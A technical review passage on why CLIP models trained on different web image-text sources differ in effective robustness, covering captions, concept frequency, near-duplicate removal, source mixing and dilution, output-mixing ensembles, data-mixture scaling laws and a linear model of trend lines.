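The mismatch rates do not correspond closely to robustness. CC-12M has three times LAION's share of mismatched pairs, yet the two sources gave similar effective robustness on all four test sets. Fang and colleagues' results also count against captions as the explanation, because their YFCC network without a text encoder was about as robust as CLIP trained on YFCC captions. Better captions clearly make CLIP learn faster, but these comparisons give little reason to think that better captions change its trend line.

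### A theoretical case for rich captions

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that rich captions do improve robustness. One of their mathematical models describes how a classifier can learn the wrong feature. For example, if most cows in the training images stand on grass, a classifier may learn to recognise the grass, because grass varies less in appearance than cows do.

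In the model, an image belongs to class $y=\pm1$ and has two features. The animal's appearance $z_c$ varies around $y$ with standard deviation $\sigma \ge 1$. The background $z_b$ stays close to a value $a=\pm1$, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ close to 1 in training. An ordinary classifier trained on this data relies mostly on the background, which is random in the test data.

CLIP behaves differently because it compares images with captions. With linear encoders, the similarity between an image with features $x$ and a caption with features $t$ is roughly $x^{\top}Ct$, where $C$ holds the average products of image and caption features in the training data. If captions describe both features fully,

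$$C \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1+\sigma^2 & 2p-1 \\ 2p-1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The class-name caption for $y$ has features $(y, 0)$, since the background says nothing about the class in the real world. The image's score for class $y$ is therefore

$$y\left[(1+\sigma^2)\,z_c + (2p-1)\,z_b\right].$$

The animal gets a weight of at least 2 and the background a weight of at most 1. With $\sigma = 1$ and $p$ close to 1, this gives about 81% accuracy on the test data, compared with 50% for a classifier that uses only the background. The animal's extra weight, $\sigma^2$, comes from captions that describe how individual cows differ. It disappears if the captions are just "cow", and Xue and colleagues conclude that label-only captions do not improve robustness.

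They also describe a second mechanism, in which details in the captions of one class help the model learn another. If every picture labelled as a tree has green leaves, a supervised classifier may treat leaves as part of being a tree. A CLIP model can learn that trees can be leafless from a wolf picture whose caption mentions a bare tree in the background.

Xue and colleagues report support for the theory from CLIP models trained on COCO and Conceptual Captions and tested on shifted versions of ImageNet. This seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, who found that CLIP was no more robust than a classifier trained on the same Flickr images. The two results may be compatible if Flickr text describes too little for the effect to appear. The theory compares CLIP with supervised classifiers, so it does not directly predict which of two web sources will produce the more robust CLIP model.

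### Concept frequency and class balance

A source could also help by containing more examples of the classes in a test set. Udandarao and colleagues counted how many training pairs had each concept in both the image and the caption, and compared the counts with the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP models trained on Conceptual Captions, CC-12M, YFCC-15M and LAION-400M. In every case, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency $f$:

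$$\mathrm{acc} \approx a + b\log_{10} f.$$

With a hypothetical slope of $b = 10$ points, going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept would add 10 points, and the next 10 points would take another 9,000 examples. This is a problem because more than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets. Udandarao and colleagues built a test set from 290 of the rarest, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet.

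The relationship is a correlation, and common objects might also be easier to recognise. To test it further, the researchers took a training set of 200 million pairs and removed the 50 million LAION pairs most similar to the test sets. They also examined models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a different mix of concepts. The pattern held in both checks, but neither varied only how often a concept appeared.

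Concept frequency predicts accuracy well but explains the robustness gaps between sources poorly. The sources have similar concept frequencies, and the most similar ones can still differ in robustness. YFCC and CC-12M have a correlation of 0.97, yet CC-12M was far ahead of YFCC on ImageNet-R. LAION and CC-12M have a lower correlation, 0.74, but nearly the same robustness. These correlations cover thousands of concepts, so they could hide differences in a few classes. They also count a drawing of a dog and a photograph of a dog as the same concept.

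ImageNet-Sketch gives another reason for doubt. It shares ImageNet's classes, so a source with more examples of those classes should raise accuracy on both test sets and move a model along its line. ImageNet-R and ObjectNet cover only some of the classes, so a source's class coverage could affect robustness more there. Selection rules can change which concepts a dataset covers. Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions* describes a rule for the 3.3-million set that kept only concepts with more than 100 mentions, and so dropped "baguette" and "bridle".

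Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, studied the balance between common and rare classes by changing the training data directly. They called a model robust if its accuracy on a class depended only weakly on how often that class appeared in the training data. This differs from effective robustness because it involves no shifted test set.

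CLIP favoured common classes less than supervised classifiers did. Wen and colleagues traced part of the difference to how CLIP trains. A batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions contains only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so a rare class doesn't compete with every common class at each step. When they trained a supervised classifier on a random subset of the classes at each step, its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of CLIP trained on simple class-name captions. Subsets of around 100 classes worked best.

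Adding more of the original Flickr text to the captions improved accuracy and reduced the bias towards common classes. In a LAION subset matched to ImageNet's classes, giving the classes the same frequencies as in ImageNet-Captions reduced the bias. More varied images within each class also reduced it. A more balanced source should therefore do better on rare classes, but these experiments do not show whether it would also lie on a higher trend line.

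### Near-copies of the test images

Models trained on LAION might do well on sketches simply because LAION contains the test sketches or very similar pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2023) tested this by removing such pictures and retraining. Unlike most of the work on captions and concepts, their experiment both changes the data directly and compares the results with the ImageNet trend line.

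Similarity here means the cosine between two images' vectors in an existing CLIP model. The first results seemed to support the suspicion that overlap with the test sets helps explain CLIP's robustness. A LAION-trained model correctly classified 69% of the test sketches that had a near-identical image in LAION, but only 35% of those whose closest LAION image was quite different. LAION-400M contained near-copies of 1,553 test sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of only 18.

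To test how much similarity to the test images mattered, Mayilvahanan and colleagues started from a deduplicated LAION set of 200 million pairs and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image was. They repeated this for each test set and trained a new CLIP model each time.

| Test set | Test images with a near-copy in LAION-400M | LAION images removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
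|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 24 of 10,000 | 0.3 million | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 297 of 30,000 | 5.7 million | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,553 of 50,889 | 8.3 million | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| ObjectNet | 0 of 18,574 | 0.3 million | 44.0 | 43.7 |

The largest drop was 5.4 points, on ImageNet-Sketch. The retrained CLIP model scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 44.8% on the sketches. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet score would get only about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP's effective robustness was about 31 points, down from about 36. Very similar images therefore accounted for roughly a seventh of CLIP's advantage on sketches. They made almost no difference on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet.

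Near-copies are an even weaker explanation for the six-source results. Nguyen and colleagues trained on about 4% of LAION-400M. If each duplicated sketch has one copy in LAION, a random sample of that size would include copies of about 60 of the 50,889 test sketches. These copies could add only about a tenth of a point to accuracy, whereas LAION was about 13 points ahead of YFCC in Shi and colleagues' results.

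The experiment does not rule out a more general benefit from drawings. The procedure removed a sketch of a dog if it was too similar to a test sketch, but it left other sketches of dogs, cats and chairs in the training data. After the removal, Mayilvahanan and colleagues still counted 8.9 million LAION images just below the similarity limit for ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. They left open whether a model could recognise a sketched dog if it had seen only photographs of dogs and sketches of other things. Later experiments addressed this question directly by sorting LAION images by style.

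Other results in the study suggest that the broader supply of similar images matters a good deal. Removing the 50 to 150 million LAION images most similar to the sketches reduced accuracy on them much more than removing the same number at random. But removing the half of the 200 million pairs least similar to the test sets did not reduce average accuracy. Removing images similar to the sketches also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R, from 72.9% to 69.4%. Some of the same training images evidently help on both test sets, which may be why models trained on LAION did well on both.

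### Matching the explanations to the six sources

No experiment has varied the captions, concepts and image styles of all six sources one at a time, so any explanation of their particular strengths is partly conjecture. A source's supply of images that resemble a test set seems the most promising explanation for the differences between trend lines, and caption quality may explain the differences in how much data a model needs.

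Shutterstock's lead on ImageNet-Sketch probably comes from its stock illustrations. At least five of the Shutterstock samples that Nguyen and colleagues print have captions that mention vector graphics, an icon or an illustration, and the hand-drawn eucalyptus plant is close in style to a test sketch. The site's captions may also help, because they often name both the object and the kind of picture.

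LAION and CC-12M may do well on ImageNet-R for a similar reason. Both draw on all kinds of web pages, including shops and design sites as well as photo collections. The printed CC-12M samples include a toy machine, a digital model of a tugboat, an outline drawing of a farmer and hoodies with animal designs, which resemble ImageNet-R's renditions. RedCaps comes from forums chosen for photographs, and the YFCC samples are mostly snapshots of people, places and events, so both probably contain fewer renditions. Wikipedia is harder to explain this way because its samples include engravings and banknotes, although these rarely show ImageNet's everyday objects.

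RedCaps' lead on ObjectNet is harder to explain. RedCaps comes from forums about hobbies, pets and things people own or make, which users often photograph at home. These photos may show objects from more angles and in more cluttered settings than stock or product photos. Concept coverage could also contribute, because ObjectNet consists of household objects. Separating the effects of photo style and concept coverage would require a version of RedCaps with the same objects but more conventional photos.

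Captions better explain YFCC's inefficiency. In Entezari and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, one LAION pair was as useful as five to six YFCC pairs, close to the Stanford researchers' ratio for COCO and YFCC. The two studies used different data and tasks, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Retraining on 15 million YFCC images with new captions would test whether captions are the cause.

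## Experiments that mix sources, and ensembles that predict the result

RedCaps gives the best robustness on household objects, and Shutterstock gives the best on sketches. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on several mixtures of sources, but the resulting models did not have the strengths of all their sources. On distribution shifts where the sources differ in robustness, a mixture's trend line fell below that of the best single source. When a mixture had two sources, its line fell between theirs.

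Nguyen and colleagues call training on a mix of sources "input mixing." With a fixed budget of training pairs, each pair added from one source replaces a pair from another. A union keeps all the pairs from every source, so it increases the amount of data as well as changing its composition. Only the change in composition should move the trend line.

### Mixing YFCC and LAION

Most of the experiments combine YFCC with LAION. Nguyen and colleagues first fixed the training set size at 15 million pairs and trained CLIP models on YFCC alone, on LAION alone, or on 7.5 million pairs from each. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where LAION produces much more robust models than YFCC, the mixture's line lay between the other two. On ImageNet-V2, the two sources have almost the same line, so mixing them could hardly change it.

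The results appear only as plots, but Shi and colleagues' margins on ImageNet-R, 6 points for YFCC and 19 for LAION, allow a rough estimate of how much mixing reduces robustness. If a mixture's margin were exactly halfway between the two, it would be 12 or 13 points, so replacing half of the LAION pairs with YFCC pairs would lower robustness on renditions by 6 or 7 points.

Next, Nguyen and colleagues stopped holding the dataset size fixed and trained on all 30 million pairs. The union's line was nearly the same as that of the 15-million mixture. The union contains the two sources in almost equal parts (14.8 and 15.5 million), so the smaller mixture is roughly a random half of it, and random subsets of a dataset share its trend line. The model trained on the union was less robust than the LAION-only model, even though it had essentially all the same LAION data plus 15 million other pairs.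 This is possible because effective robustness compares models at equal ImageNet accuracy. If the Flickr photos help a model recognise photographs more than drawings, the model can improve on both and still end up on a lower line.

They then varied the proportions from all YFCC to all LAION, keeping the total at 15 million samples. The line moved smoothly from YFCC's position to LAION's, with no sign of a threshold. If a model needed only a modest number of LAION's drawings to learn what drawings look like, a mixture with a small share of LAION might already have been close to LAION's line.

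Adding all 5 million Wikipedia pairs to LAION's 15.5 million would make a dataset that is about one-quarter Wikipedia. If the proportions determine the line, as the sweep suggests, models trained on this dataset should fall closer to LAION's line than models trained on an equal mixture.

### Other combinations

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ratio experiment with YFCC and RedCaps. Again, every mixture's line lay between the lines of the two sources. Neither source does well on ImageNet-R, and RedCaps' advantage is on ObjectNet, so the pattern does not depend on LAION or on drawings.

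Another experiment combined 2.7 million pairs from each of the six sources, 16.2 million in all. The resulting models were less robust on each shift than models trained only on the best source for that shift. Equal shares gave Wikipedia as much weight as LAION, although Wikipedia is one of the weaker sources on ImageNet-R.

The last mixing experiment used no captions. It combined CIFAR-10 with CINIC-10, another collection of small images in the same ten classes. Nguyen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers (ResNets of three sizes) on 50,000 images from one dataset, from the other, or from both in varying proportions. They varied the training time to get a range of accuracies, then plotted accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set against accuracy on the CINIC-10 test set. The lines for the mixtures again fell between the lines for the two datasets.

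This experiment shows that the pattern does not require a text encoder or a contrastive loss, but it is a less demanding test than the others. CINIC-10 already mixes CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet images, so adding CIFAR-10 images only increases their share. Each training set also matches one of the two test sets, so a model trained on a mixture unsurprisingly falls between the models trained on each set alone.

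### What dilution means

Nguyen and colleagues describe the robustness of the better source as diluted. Suppose source A gives more robust models than source B on some shift. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the effective robustness of the three kinds of model is then ordered as

$$\rho_B \le \rho_{\text{mix}} \le \rho_A.$$

A model trained on the mixture is less robust than one trained on the better source alone, and more robust than one trained on the worse source alone. This dilution describes the height of the line, so it does not imply that adding data makes a model less accurate.

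The sketch below uses invented numbers to show the difference. The circles mark the trend line of the better source, and the crosses mark the trend line of that source combined with a second one.

```
Accuracy on shifted test set (%)
 44 |                          o
 42 |                      o
 40 |                  o
 38 |              o           x
 36 |          o           U
 34 |      S           x
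 32 |  o           x
 30 |          x
 28 |      x
    +-----------------------------
       28  30  32  34  36  38  40
          ImageNet accuracy (%)
```

Model S, trained only on the better source, scores 30% on ImageNet and 34% on the shifted test set. Model U, trained on both sources combined, scores 38% and 36%, so it is the better choice of the two. But a model on the better source's line would score 42% on the shifted set at 38% on ImageNet, 6 points more than U. Collecting more data from the better source would therefore probably be more useful than adding the second source, though if no more were available, combining the two could still be the best option.

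A mixture can also be a sensible choice for someone who does not know what kinds of images a model will face, because it can improve the model's weakest result. Suppose one source gives 10 points of effective robustness on renditions and 2 on household objects, and another gives 2 and 8. An even mixture might give about 6 and 5, which is not the best on either test but raises the lowest result from 2 points to 5. YFCC and LAION are a poor pair for this purpose because LAION was at least as robust as YFCC on all four test sets in Shi and colleagues' measurements. RedCaps and Shutterstock have more complementary strengths, but among the mixtures that Nguyen and colleagues trained, only the six-source one contains both.

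Once a dataset builder has tested the sources separately, Nguyen and colleagues recommend taking more samples from the higher-quality ones. They argue that sampling randomly from every available source for the sake of diversity does not produce a better dataset. This advice is easy to follow when one source is best on every shift that matters. When the ranking changes with the shift, as it did among their six sources, the builder has to decide which shifts matter most before judging which sources are higher-quality. Diversity can also mean variety in image styles rather than the number of websites, and robustness rose with the variety of styles in the controlled experiments of *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025).

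Adding data can lower accuracy in other settings. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) studied models that predict whether patients in intensive care will die, using records from American hospitals. When a hospital had already used all its own records, adding those of one of 11 other hospitals could make predictions for its own patients either better or worse. A larger training set helps, but the new records also make the training data less like that hospital's patients.

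They illustrate this with a simple formula. If $\delta_1$ is the distance between the hospital's own training records and its test patients, and $\delta_2$ is the distance for the added records, a training set of $n$ records that includes $n_1$ of its own has distance

$$\delta = \frac{n_1}{n}\,\delta_1 + \left(1-\frac{n_1}{n}\right)\delta_2.$$

If the hospital's own records had a distance of 0.1 and outside records had a distance of 0.5, adding 30,000 outside records to 10,000 of the hospital's own would raise the distance to 0.4, the weighted average. Real measures of distance do not average this simply, but Shen and colleagues prove a weaker version of this result for a broad family of them.

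The hospital result is about accuracy on the population that the first source represents. In the CLIP experiments, no web source represents ImageNet or the shifted sets in the same way, and the main finding is about the relation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets. Dilution therefore neither predicts nor rules out a loss of accuracy like the one in the hospital data.

### Mixtures in other studies

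Shi and colleagues trained many models on mixed data while developing their own measure of robustness. The largest set was trained on CIFAR-10 and the matching ImageNet classes, combined at various ratios. They compared 38 of these models with 21 trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 89 trained on ImageNet alone. They fitted one baseline to all 148 models, so negative values mean less robust than the group as a whole. The test sets below are later collections in the style of CIFAR-10.

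| Average effective robustness (points) | CIFAR-10 only | Mixed | ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, given accuracy on CIFAR-10 | −1.68 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10.2, given accuracy on CIFAR-10 | −1.65 | −0.64 | 3.91 |
| CIFAR-10.1, given accuracy on both datasets | −1.43 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10.2, given accuracy on both datasets | −0.76 | 0.03 | 0.56 |

In the first two rows, the mixed models fall between the two single-source groups, as Nguyen and colleagues found. These figures are averages over many ratios, and individual models varied by a point or two, so the averages support the general pattern but don't show that the line moves smoothly.

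The last two rows, which account for accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, suggest another way to understand it. On the logit scale, nearly all the models lay close to one plane:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}) \approx w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + w_2\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2) + b.$$

On CIFAR-10.2, the plane explains 99.6% of the variation in accuracy, while a line based on CIFAR-10 accuracy alone explains 98.1%. Changing the mixture changes the balance between a model's accuracies on the two familiar test sets, which moves the model across the plane. On a plot that shows only one of those accuracies, this movement appears as a series of separate lines.

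By this account, a model trained on a mixture of YFCC and LAION is less robust than one trained on LAION alone because it gains accuracy on ImageNet-like photographs without a matching gain on LAION-like images. Shi and colleagues trained CLIP models on ImageNet combined with YFCC and on ImageNet combined with LAION, but not on YFCC combined with LAION, so the explanation remains untested for that pair.

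*Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) describes a similar experiment with classifiers trained on six combinations of real and computer-generated images of 100 ImageNet classes. As in the ratio sweep, the amount of data and its composition had separate effects. More images of either kind raised accuracy on the shifted test sets, while a larger share of generated images raised effective robustness.

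All these comparisons depend on each mixture having a clear trend line, which may not always exist. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) reports that the linear trend does not hold for every shift and every model once newer network designs are included, even among models with the same pretraining data. Every CLIP model that Nguyen and colleagues trained had the same ResNet-50 image encoder, so their experiments could not show whether a mixture would lie on a different line with another encoder.

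### Forecasting a mixture's line by averaging outputs

Mixing experiments take a lot of compute because each new mixture needs its own training run. Nguyen and colleagues found they could predict a mixture's trend line from models trained on each source separately. Their method, which they call output mixing, is a form of ensembling.

1. Train one CLIP model on each source.
2. Take a saved copy of each model from the same epoch, that is, after the same number of passes over its data.
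3. Have each model score a test image against every class name.
4. Average the two scores for each class with equal weights, and choose the class with the highest average.
5. Measure the accuracy of these choices on ImageNet and on a shifted test set, and plot the result as one point.

An ensemble can average the scores of a model trained on YFCC and a model trained on LAION. Suppose the test image is a sketch of a broom. The YFCC model gives "broom" a score of 21 and "mop" 23, while the LAION model gives them 26 and 22. The averages are 23.5 and 22.5, so the ensemble correctly predicts "broom", although the YFCC model alone would have predicted "mop". Because the ensemble combines only the final scores, the two models keep their own encoders, and their image vectors need not be comparable. Copies of the models saved at other epochs give further data points.

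The points from the YFCC and LAION models closely followed the line of a single CLIP model trained on equal amounts of both. Nguyen and colleagues then repeated the test with other combinations:

| Models whose scores they averaged | Single model for comparison |
|---|---|
| YFCC–LAION mixture (5 million pairs each) and CC-12M (5 million) | All 15 million pairs |
| YFCC–CC-12M mixture (3 million each) and Shutterstock (3 million) | All 9 million pairs |
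| YFCC–CC-12M mixture (3 million each) and RedCaps (3 million) | All 9 million pairs |
| Six models, each trained on 2.7 million pairs from one source | All 16.2 million pairs |
| ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10 | Equal mixture of the two |

In each case the ensemble lay on the trend line of the model trained on the combined data. The tests with an existing mixture are the most relevant to practice. Someone who already has a model trained on two sources can train a small model on a third, average the two models' outputs, and estimate where the trend line would move before training a new model on all three sources.

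Predicting results with ensembles saves more training runs as the number of sources grows. Six sources can form 57 equal mixtures of two or more. Testing them all directly would take 57 training runs, but every corresponding ensemble could be built from just six single-source models.

Output mixing predicts the trend line a new model will fall on, but not its position on that line. An ensemble of two weak models and a single model trained on all their data may share a trend line but have quite different accuracies. Output mixing can therefore indicate that adding RedCaps would improve robustness on ObjectNet, but not whether the new model would reach 30% or 40% accuracy on ImageNet. That depends on how quickly models learn from the combined data, which must be estimated separately.

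It is also unclear how precise the forecast is, because Nguyen and colleagues judged the match from plots and gave no average error. They varied the weights of the YFCC and LAION models between 0 and 1, but compared the ensemble only with a model trained on an equal mixture of the data. It is therefore unknown whether weights of 25% and 75% would forecast the result of training on a 25:75 mixture.

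The 9-million-pair tests give some reason to doubt such precision. Shutterstock supplied a third of the training data but had half of the ensemble's weight, and the ensemble still fell on the mixture's line. Either the exact weights matter little, or the difference was too small to see. All the models trained on at most about 15 million pairs, so the experiments do not show that the method works for models as accurate as OpenAI's.

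### Why averaging might work

In the linear model that Nguyen and colleagues analyse, mixing training data is equivalent to averaging models, and the mixture's slope always falls between the slopes of its sources, but real CLIP models are not linear. Two later papers on other kinds of data give conditions under which averaging should reproduce a model trained on a mixture. Web images do not meet those conditions well.

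Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025), in *MixMin*, consider the best possible predictor for each source, meaning one that gives every answer its true probability in that source. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, derive a more general version for language models. Applied to images, the argument is short. Let $\lambda_i$ be source $i$'s share of the mixture, $D_i(x)$ the probability of drawing image $x$ from that source, and $P_i(y\mid x)$ the probability of label $y$ for that image. The best predictor for the mixture is then

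$$P_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i D_i(x)\,P_i(y\mid x)}{\sum_j \lambda_j D_j(x)}.$$

If each image appears equally often in every source, the $D$ terms cancel, and the best predictor for the mixture is the average of the single-source predictors, weighted by each source's share of the mixture. Thudi and colleagues state this condition. It holds for models that only generate data, because they have no separate input whose frequency could differ between sources.

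Web sources differ in the kinds of images they contain. Suppose drawings are ten times as common in LAION as in YFCC. For an even mixture, the formula gives the LAION predictor a weight of 10/11, or about 91%, on a drawing, whereas output mixing gives it 50%. An ideal model trained on the mixture would therefore behave almost like a LAION model on drawings, and might lose little of LAION's accuracy on sketches. The dilution that Nguyen and colleagues observed suggests that their models were far from this ideal.

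The ensembles also averaged raw scores instead of probabilities. For two models, this is equivalent to taking the square root of the product of their probabilities and rescaling, which gives more influence to a model that gives a class a very low probability. The theory makes it plausible that averaging outputs approximates training on a mixture, but does not explain why equal weights matched so well for CLIP.

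Belenki and colleagues tested such forecasts on language models and, unlike Nguyen and colleagues, measured the error. They trained one model with 280 million parameters on each of seven kinds of text, including Wikipedia, books and computer code. To forecast the result of a mixture, they averaged the models' predicted probabilities, weighted by each source's share of the mixture, and calculated the ensemble's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. They compared these forecasts with the actual losses of 48 models trained on mixtures.

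The ensemble ranked the mixtures well, with a rank correlation of 0.91 on text from the seven training sources, but its estimates of the losses had a larger error than guessing the average loss every time. When Belenki and colleagues combined the ensemble's forecasts with results from 25 training runs in a linear regression, the rank correlation rose to 0.98 and the squared error fell by a factor of more than 50. The ensemble's initial results resemble those for CLIP, where averaging predicted the trend line but not the accuracy. Adding results from a few real training runs might similarly make it possible to estimate CLIP's accuracy.

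### Later methods for choosing a mixture

Thudi and colleagues use the averaging result to search for good mixtures. They train a small model on each source, find the weights that make the averaged predictions best fit a target task, and then train a larger model on data mixed in those proportions. For a language model with 410 million parameters, finding the mixture took 0.15% of the computing power of the final run, and training on it improved the loss on the target tasks by 1 to 5%. The weights were useful even when the small models' ensemble was much worse than the final model.

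Other methods average the networks' parameters instead of their outputs. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes briefly training several copies of one language model, each on a different source. If each copy has parameters $\Theta_i$, the average $\sum_i \alpha_i \Theta_i$ approximates a model trained on the sources in proportions $\alpha_i$. The approximation requires that the copies start from the same model and that their parameters change only slightly during training. Belenki and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of models trained from scratch produced nonsensical results, so averaging would probably also fail for Nguyen and colleagues' CLIP models, which were trained from scratch.

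Even when the models being merged share a starting point, the merged model may be a poor substitute for one trained on the mixture. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that a merge of specialist language models matched a specialist only when that specialist had nearly all the weight. Models each trained on a mixture of the tasks could be merged over a wide range of proportions without such a loss. Merging single-source specialists could therefore make a mixture look worse than it is.

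The most relevant later work for image-text data fits a formula to small training runs. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, predict a model's loss from its size, its amount of training and the proportions of its sources. Their simpler version is

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $h_i$ is the share of source $i$, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text or image) in training. The researchers estimate the other quantities from small runs. They also tried a version in which the mixture affects how quickly a model benefits from more parameters or data.

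One of their experiments used four kinds of image-caption data: noisy alt-text, two higher-quality collections, and images with machine-written captions. They fitted the formula to models with 89 to 531 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of a model with 1.1 billion. The simpler formula's average error was 6.2% for machine-written captions and between 0.8% and 2.0% for the other three kinds. A model trained on the mixture the formula recommended did better than one trained on equal shares. In other experiments, about 10 mixtures were enough to fit the formula for three or four sources, and about 20 for six or eight.

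Under the formula, a mixture can have a lower loss than either source alone. For example, if both $C$ values are 1 and both exponents are ½, the mixture term is 1 for either source alone and about 0.71 for an even mixture. This is compatible with dilution, because a model can have a lower loss on a target dataset and also a lower trend line, just as model U in the sketch was more accurate than model S.

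Shukor and colleagues did not measure robustness, and they trained their image encoders to predict image and caption tokens rather than to match images with captions, as CLIP does. However, their formulas can predict loss on target data that comes from none of the training sources. In principle, researchers could fit one formula for ImageNet and another for ImageNet-Sketch, then use both to estimate how accurate a model trained on a given mixture would be and which trend line it would lie on. They would first have to work out how loss relates to accuracy, which Shukor and colleagues left for later work.

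*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compares a new formula of this kind with Shukor and colleagues' simpler one and three other methods in four language-model experiments. Models trained on the mixtures chosen with the new formula predicted test text best in all four.

Methods based on small models generally assume that a mixture that does well at small scale will also do well at large scale. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) calls this the core assumption of RegMix, one of the best-known of these methods. Belenki and colleagues found that how well the assumption holds depends on the goal. Using models with 70 million parameters to rank mixtures worked well for loss on one kind of web text, but less well for several measures combined. Choosing a mixture to be robust to several shifts poses a similar problem.

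In *DecoupleMix*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and output text. They searched for good proportions with a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.5 billion training tokens, then kept the same mix for longer runs. Their baseline combined all the datasets that passed a quality filter, each in proportion to its size.

| Average score on 16 benchmarks | 2.5 billion tokens | 5 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
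|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling all filtered data | 56.6 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| Chosen mixture | 58.2 | 60.2 | 61.1 |

The chosen mixture kept its advantage with more training. With 5 billion tokens, it did slightly better than the pooled data with 10 billion. The mixture also set the weight of each dataset within each broad category, so the gain does not come only from the balance between categories.

Xie and colleagues also compared ways of adding a new dataset for reading text in images. Simply adding it to the pool raised scores on reading tasks by 1.5 points but lowered scores on general tasks by 1.1, because reading now made up a larger share of the training data. When they kept the total budget and each category's share fixed, and reweighted only the datasets within the reading category, reading scores rose by 0.3 points and no other category changed by more than 0.6. Most of the 1.5-point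 gain in reading had therefore come from the larger share of reading data. The average gain was similar for both methods, at 0.1 points for the first and 0.2 for the second.

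## A linear model of mixing and filtering

Nguyen and colleagues support their mixing experiments with a mathematical model in which dilution always occurs. The model replaces images with points in a high-dimensional space, and CLIP with a classifier that averages its training examples. Its three theorems concern the trend line of a single source, the line of a mixture, and the effect of filtering data with an existing model. The model is simple enough that we can see which assumption each result depends on, and what would have to change for a mixture to be more robust than its best source.

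### Why one source gives one line

The model has two equally common classes, labelled $y=\pm1$. In every data source and test set, an example has the form

$$x = y\,\theta + \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert}{\rho}\,z,$$

where $\theta$ is the direction that separates the classes and $z$ is noise, equally strong in each of the $d$ dimensions. The number $\rho$ (unrelated here to effective robustness) sets how clearly the classes stand out, and its square is the signal-to-noise ratio. Each source and test set has its own $\theta$ and $\rho$. Photographs from two websites might have nearly the same $\theta$, while photographs and sketches would have directions further apart.

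The classifier multiplies each training example by its label, so that both classes point the same way, and takes the average:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i .$$

The classifier assigns a new example to the positive class if the example's inner product with $\hat\theta$ is positive. With $n$ training examples, the average is $\theta$ plus noise that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. To represent other training algorithms, the researchers multiply this noise by a factor $\xi$.

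Let the reference test, which plays the part of ImageNet, have direction $\theta_1$ and strength $\rho_1$. In this notation, Miller and colleagues' formula for the accuracy of a linear classifier becomes

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) = \rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\hat\theta).$$

In high dimensions, the noise in $\hat\theta$ is almost perpendicular to both $\theta$ and $\theta_1$. It makes $\hat\theta$ longer but hardly changes its inner product with $\theta_1$, so the cosine shrinks by a factor $k$:

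$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) \approx k\,\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta), \qquad k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\xi^2 d/(\rho^2 n)}}.$$

The shifted test has its own direction $\theta_2$ and strength $\rho_2$, but $k$ is the same because the classifier is the same. Dividing one accuracy by the other removes $k$, and with it the sample size and the algorithm:

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)} \approx \frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}.$$

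This is Theorem 1. More data or a less noisy algorithm raises $k$ and moves a model along its line, while the direction of the training data determines the line's slope. Every line passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, which is chance level for two classes. A slope of 1 means that the shift doesn't reduce accuracy, so for slopes below 1, a steeper line means a more robust model.

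In Miller and colleagues' model, the classifier was independent of the shift, and all classifiers shared one slope. Here the slope depends on the source through the two cosines, so different sources can have different lines. This may also explain why all six web sources gave nearly the same line on ImageNet-V2. If a shifted test has almost the same direction as the reference test, the two cosines cancel for every source and the slope is $\rho_2/\rho_1$. The shifted test is harder, but no source has an advantage on it.

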